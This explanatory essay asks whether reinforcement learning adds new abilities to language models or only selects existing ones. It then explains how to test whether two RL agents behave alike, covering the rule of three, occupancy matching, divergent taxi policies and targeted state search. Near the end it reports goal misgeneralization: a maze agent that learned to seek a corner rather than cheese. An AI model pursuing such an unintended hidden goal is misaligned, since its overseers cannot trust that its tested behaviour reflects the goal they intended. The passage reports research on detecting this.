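Reinforcement learning clearly makes language models better at the problems they are trained for, but researchers disagree about whether it gives them new abilities or makes them more likely to use strategies the base model already had. Akgül and colleagues take the second view and call the effect "sparse policy selection".

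The usual test gives each model many attempts at a problem and counts it as solved if any attempt is correct. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that is right only 1% of the time will solve the problem within 256 attempts with a probability of about 92%. If a trained model is merely more reliable, the base model should catch up as k grows. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues that found this pattern, and it appeared in their own results on the 120 AIME problems:

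| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 4B | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained, 4B | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Borrowed tokens, 4B | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Base, 8B | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Trained, 8B | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
| Borrowed tokens, 8B | 27.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 72.5% |

By 256 attempts, both trained models had lost their lead. This supports the selection view, but lucky answers may account for part of this result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would solve about 23% of the problems. The smaller base model also averaged 9.4 different answers in 16 attempts, against 8.0 for the trained one, which gave it more chances to be right by luck.

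The trained model's attempts also resembled each other more. Among 16 responses, it had an average of 3.2 different openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model and 9.7 with borrowed tokens. At 256 attempts, borrowing solved 6.1 percentage points more problems than the 4B trained model (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0) and 5.9 points more than the base model, though the second interval includes zero (−0.3 to 10.7). A mixture that took 92% of whole responses from the trained model and the rest from the base model solved only 61.45%, so the benefit came from combining the models within a response. Borrowing took extra computation because both models ran at every token. The trained model's choices were more useful than its own results at 256 attempts suggest.

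Akgül and colleagues offer a different argument for selection. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, trains on the base model's own responses to 50 problems that it solves only some of the time. At positions of high entropy, it makes the tokens from correct responses more likely and those from incorrect ones less likely. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 58.6% to 70.6%. Two versions trained by reinforcement learning scored 65.6% and 73.2%. ReasonMaxxer cost about $5, compared with roughly $600 and $6,300 for those versions. The result shows that responses the base model can already produce are enough for a large gain. The method is very close to a single round of reinforcement learning, since it rewards correct responses and penalises incorrect ones, although Akgül and colleagues describe it as free of reinforcement learning.

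Training does more than make the base model's most probable responses even more probable, contrary to the simplest form of the selection view. If it did only that, one could get the same effect without training. Zhang and colleagues tried this with power sampling, which aims to draw whole responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the base model. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 73.5%, far below the trained model's 84.4%. On the AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, it stayed at 10.0%.

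Some of the strongest evidence for new ability comes from tasks in which a model acts, sees the result and acts again. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared trained models with their base models on programming, tool use, database queries and a grid game called FrozenLake. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew.

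The trained model's individual steps were no better than the base model's, except after an error. Zhu and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with its trained version by sampling 16 actions from each in the same states and scoring them. The trained model did better in only 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of programming states. When the researchers inserted an error first, it did better in 65.7% and 67.3%. When both models continued from the same errors, the trained model completed 51.3% of FrozenLake games and 38.5% of programming tasks, compared with 38.6% and 22.9% for the base model.

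The FrozenLake scores assume perfect play after each action, so an action that scores poorly may still be a good choice given how the trained model plays afterwards. The advantage also shrank, and sometimes reversed, when Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns.

Zhu and colleagues explain that small differences at each step become large over a whole run because the probabilities multiply. On a set of command-line tasks, the base model assigned only somewhat lower probabilities to the trained model's single actions than to its own. But the trained model's log-probability for a whole successful run was about 228 higher than the base model's, which makes the run roughly 10⁹⁹ times as likely under the trained model. This ratio exaggerates the difference in ability because it applies to one exact sequence of words, and the base model might solve the task with others. The comparison over many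 attempts avoids that problem.

*KARL* (2026) also reports new ability in agents that gather knowledge to answer questions. After three rounds of training, the model did better with two attempts than its base model, GLM 4.5 Air, did with sixteen. It also solved some training problems that the base model had failed sixteen times. But sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model couldn't solve them. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 72% chance of failing sixteen times in a row. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained had a clear lead at sixteen attempts but lost it by 256.

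Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or mainly makes existing ones more reliable may also depend on the training method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that training on a planned sequence of problems often improved results with both few and many attempts, while ordinary training was less dependable at 256 attempts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced a target solution about 0.5% of the time. Training that rewarded only full success failed, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. At 0.5%, the base model would still produce the target at least once in 256 attempts about 72% of the time, so the result is clearer evidence of a large gain in reliability than of a new ability.

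Artificial tasks give a clearer answer because researchers control what the model has already learned. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used invented biographies to separate two skills: recalling learned facts and using new facts from the text. A model that had learned the combined task by imitation scored 90% on familiar facts and reasoning paths but 18% on new ones. Reinforcement learning closed this gap, but only if the model had first mastered each skill separately. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine given numbers into a target. The models then handled larger sets of numbers and new arrangements of operations, though some arrangements remained difficult.

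*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared training on single operations with training on tasks that combine them, using models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Only training on the combined tasks substantially improved performance on those tasks. Together, these experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in ways it could not before, provided it already has the skills.

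Both sides can therefore be partly right. A base model gives almost every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write nearly any solution. A "new ability" has to mean something the base model would almost never do within a realistic number of attempts. Most AIME problems that the trained 4B model can solve don't meet that standard, since its base model solves as many within 256 attempts. Long tasks and new combinations of skills are better candidates, because success depends on many choices in a row. The token-swapping experiments have covered only maths problems, on models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they have not yet tested the cases where new ability seems most likely.

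## If two agents never disagree in testing, are they the same?

Suppose a developer runs the old and new versions of a self-driving car through 300 simulated episodes and finds no disagreement state. The developer might draw any of three conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

- The cars act alike in the states that came up in the test.
- They act alike in every state of the simulated world.
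- They choose their actions for the same reasons.

If two agents never disagree in testing, it follows only that they agree in the states tested. They may still disagree in situations that never came up. Even if they agree in every situation the simulator can produce, they may follow different rules. In a simulator where the top lamp of every traffic light is the red one, a car that responds to the lamp's colour and a car that responds to its position will stop at the same lights. They would differ only if some traffic lights were horizontal.

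### What 300 episodes without a disagreement prove

Let p be the share of episodes that contain at least one disagreement. If the episodes are independent, the chance that n of them contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, the limit is 0.99%. If more than 1% of episodes contained a disagreement, a test of this size would have had a more than 95% chance of finding one. The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, so the limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use it when reading reports of operations on more than 30 patients without complications.

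| Episodes without a disagreement | Exact limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses the exact formula to compare two policies on the same scenarios. It counts a scenario only if one policy succeeds and the other fails, so two teams that reach the goal by different routes count as equal. To find out whether two agents act alike, a developer has to count the episodes in which their actions differ.

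If each agent has one fixed action in each state, the limit is the same whichever agent leads. Both would follow the same path until they first disagree, so an episode is equally likely to contain a disagreement under either Leader. Amitai and Amir's ten episodes for each Leader would therefore count as twenty, and if none contained a disagreement, the rate could still be as high as about 14%. Which agent leads matters more after the first disagreement, because the agents then reach different states.

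The limit does not predict the result of the next test. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, warn against treating three as a reasonable maximum for the number of events in a future sample. If the true rate is 1%, there is about a 35% chance that more than three of the next 300 episodes will contain a disagreement.

### Why episodes count and states do not

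States in the same episode share the same weather, traffic and road, so 300 episodes of 100 steps each do not provide 30,000 independent states. Treating them as independent would imply that the cars disagree in at most 3/30,000, or 0.01%, of states. Suppose 1% of episodes take place in fog, where the cars disagree at every step. They then disagree in 1% of all states, a hundred times that limit, but a test of 300 episodes still has about a 5% chance of including no fog. If the states were independent, the chance of finding no disagreement would be about 1 in 10¹³¹.

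The episodes have to be independent too. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) requires that no run influence another and that conditions stay the same between runs. It also recommends fixing the number of runs in advance. Suppose a developer discards every batch of 300 episodes that contains a disagreement and tries again with new random seeds. If the agents disagree in 1% of episodes, each batch has about a 5% chance of containing no disagreements, so the developer has about a 50% chance of getting such a batch within 14 tries. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) offers a test that lets researchers decide whether to continue as results come in, without raising the risk of a false conclusion.

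### Where the limit stops applying

Snyder and colleagues also assume that each trial's starting state is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The rule of three requires the same assumption, and its result holds only for that distribution. If a simulator always starts from one position and has no chance events, 300 episodes are one episode repeated 300 times, and the developer learns only what happens from that position.

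A change in the environment can make the limit useless. If roadworks appear in 20% of episodes and the test included none, the cars might disagree in all of those episodes and in up to 1% of the rest. The limit rises from 1% to

0.8 × 1% + 20% = 20.8%

Changes that look unimportant can still affect how an agent performs. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes a robot policy that failed all eight runs after someone reorganised the laboratory, although the researchers had matched the robot's starting conditions to those of an earlier test. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends stating which changes a test covered and claiming robustness only to those.

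### What equal visits imply

With unlimited simulation time, the developer could measure exactly how often each agent takes each action in each state. This frequency, with later steps discounted, is the *state-action occupancy*. If d(s) is the discounted number of visits to state s, as in the performance difference lemma, then

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · d(s) · π(a|s)

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove that two policies with the same occupancy visit the same states and choose each action with the same probability in every state they visit. They argue by contradiction, but a direct proof is shorter. The action probabilities in a state add up to 1, so adding up ρ(s, a) over all actions gives (1 − γ)d(s). Equal occupancies therefore mean equal visits. Wherever d(s) is above zero, dividing by this sum recovers the policy:

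π(a|s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_b ρ(s, b)

The right-hand side is the same for both agents, so their policies match in visited states. In an unvisited state, the fraction is 0/0, so the agents could do anything.

Two agents can visit the same states equally often and still disagree in every one, so matching only the states is not enough. For example, two patrol cars that circle the same block in opposite directions, from random starting points, visit every part of it equally often. The theorem also assumes that an agent's choice depends only on the current state. An agent with a memory could toss a coin to choose between two actions, then alternate between them. In a world with one state, it would have the same occupancy as an agent that tosses a coin at every step.

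Bergerault and colleagues use a two-player game, adapted from earlier work, to show how much an unvisited state can matter. Two pairs of players have identical occupancies and earn nothing. If the first player in either pair changes its moves, the game enters a state that neither pair normally visits, where both players collect a point. In one pair, the second player's choice there stops the rewards after that point. In the other, it lets both players keep collecting a point at every step, worth 99 points in total with γ = 0.99. Similarly, two cars might behave identically while the vehicle beside them holds its speed, but differently when its driver cuts in.

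### Eighty-two taxis that behave identically

Gross and colleagues tested whether policies that behave identically can still differ internally. Their only environment was a grid world in which a taxi picks up passengers and drops them off before its fuel runs out. The first passenger's location and destination are fixed, but later ones are random, so the same policy can produce different runs. They used model checking, which covers every passenger who could appear, whereas sampling runs would give only an estimate.

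The researchers computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs, then trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, using the same data but different random seeds. The networks fell into ten groups by behaviour. The largest group contained 82 networks, which behaved identically and always completed five jobs. The other 18 sometimes or always failed.

To look for internal differences, Gross and colleagues measured how strongly a small change in each of the ten inputs affected a network's output. They combined the results over all the training states and ranked the inputs by importance. One policy ranked fuel second and the taxi's horizontal position third, while another reversed them. The paper lists nine groups of policies with the same ranking, containing 21 policies in total.

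These rankings are weak evidence that the taxis had different reasons for their choices. The same four inputs were at the top for all 21 listed policies, and the passenger indicator was always fifth. A ranking also doesn't show whether second and third place were far apart or nearly tied. The top input in every case was a flag that marks the end of the episode, which can hardly guide a taxi's choices before then.

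Gross and colleagues then took five of the identical policies with different rankings and increased the number of jobs. The table shows the probability of completing all of them:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 or 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
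| Fifth | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the five | 1 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice among their actions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These policies would have agreed in every episode with five jobs, however many were run. With seven jobs, one policy always succeeded and two always failed. Exact agreement on the five-job task therefore did not show that the policies would agree on a slightly longer version of it.

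At seven jobs, letting the five policies vote was much better than picking one at random. At eight jobs, the vote always failed, while the second policy alone succeeded 23% of the time. The last row gives the best result possible when every action must be one that at least one of the five policies would take. To achieve that result, an ensemble would still need a way to choose the right action each time. In practice, the restriction helps by reducing the model checker's search from 72,064 states to 6,209.

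Gross and colleagues attribute the divergence to the policies' internal differences. The experiment doesn't show that the importance rankings captured those differences, because it had no comparison group. Five policies with the same ranking might have diverged just as much.

### Choosing states that could separate the agents

If two agents never disagree from the usual starting positions, more episodes from the same positions will tighten the limit but won't reach new kinds of situation. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe several ways to reach states that an agent would not reach by itself:

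- Let the agent play for a while, then take 10 or 20 random actions.
- Start from a position that a human player reached.
- Start partway through another agent's run.
- Edit the starting position to create a state that no sequence of actions could produce.

They used these methods to test single agents on Amidar, a game in which the player fills in line segments on a board while avoiding enemies. Filling in up to four segments in advance, or moving the player's starting position, made a trained agent mostly stand still. Agents trained on boards with these changes reached 77% and 90% of the normal score, so the changed boards were not much harder.

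To compare two agents, a developer can put both in each of these states and let each take a turn as Leader. A third agent's runs are useful because they can include states that neither agent would reach. The edits should resemble changes that could occur in use, since a disagreement about a car floating above the road would not matter in practice.

Random edits may still miss a rare difference. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) shows that when many equally good policies each behave unusually in a different branch of the environment, a tester may have to check nearly every branch to tell which policy is in use.

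A search can do better when it has information to guide it. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a second agent, the challenger, on records of the first agent's behaviour. Their program then repeatedly made small changes to a starting state and ran both agents from each changed state. It favoured starts that led to unfamiliar states, to a large advantage for the challenger, or to paths with little overlap. The agents' average scores were close, for instance 495.7 and 496.0 in CartPole. Yet in five tasks, two-hour searches found an average of 2,518 starts per task from which the challenger scored higher.

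That number overstates how varied the differences were. The search counted any advantage, however small, and many starts were nearly the same. In one task, 3,752 of them fell into about 58 cells of a grid. Because the search looked for differences in reward, it could also miss differences between two agents that earned the same score in different ways.

*Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) uses a model of the world to find the states where a decision most affects safety, and tests the agent there even if it rarely visits them. This is a sensible way to look for dangerous mistakes, but agreement in these states is weaker evidence that two agents are alike elsewhere, because competent agents tend to agree when the best action is much better than the next best.

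To find out whether two agents have the same goal, the developer needs to test them in situations where different goals call for different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse trained to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. When the cheese is there, a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks the corner can take the same path, so a test that used only those mazes would never distinguish the two goals, but moving the cheese once could. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to head for the corner unless about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a second task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

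The developer may not know which goals a test should distinguish. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, and then trained some of them to reach a different object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. Agents that had learned two goals often kept some preference for features of the first object, even when the second did not share them. Two agents with the same final task could therefore pursue different objects when given a choice. Records of earlier training suggest which pairs of objects to test.

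The developer should keep the results of such targeted tests separate from those of the random episodes. The rule of three doesn't apply to starts that a person or a search program picked, because they are not a random sample of the situations the agents will meet. A disagreement found this way proves that the agents differ, but the developer still needs the random episodes to estimate how often the agents will disagree.
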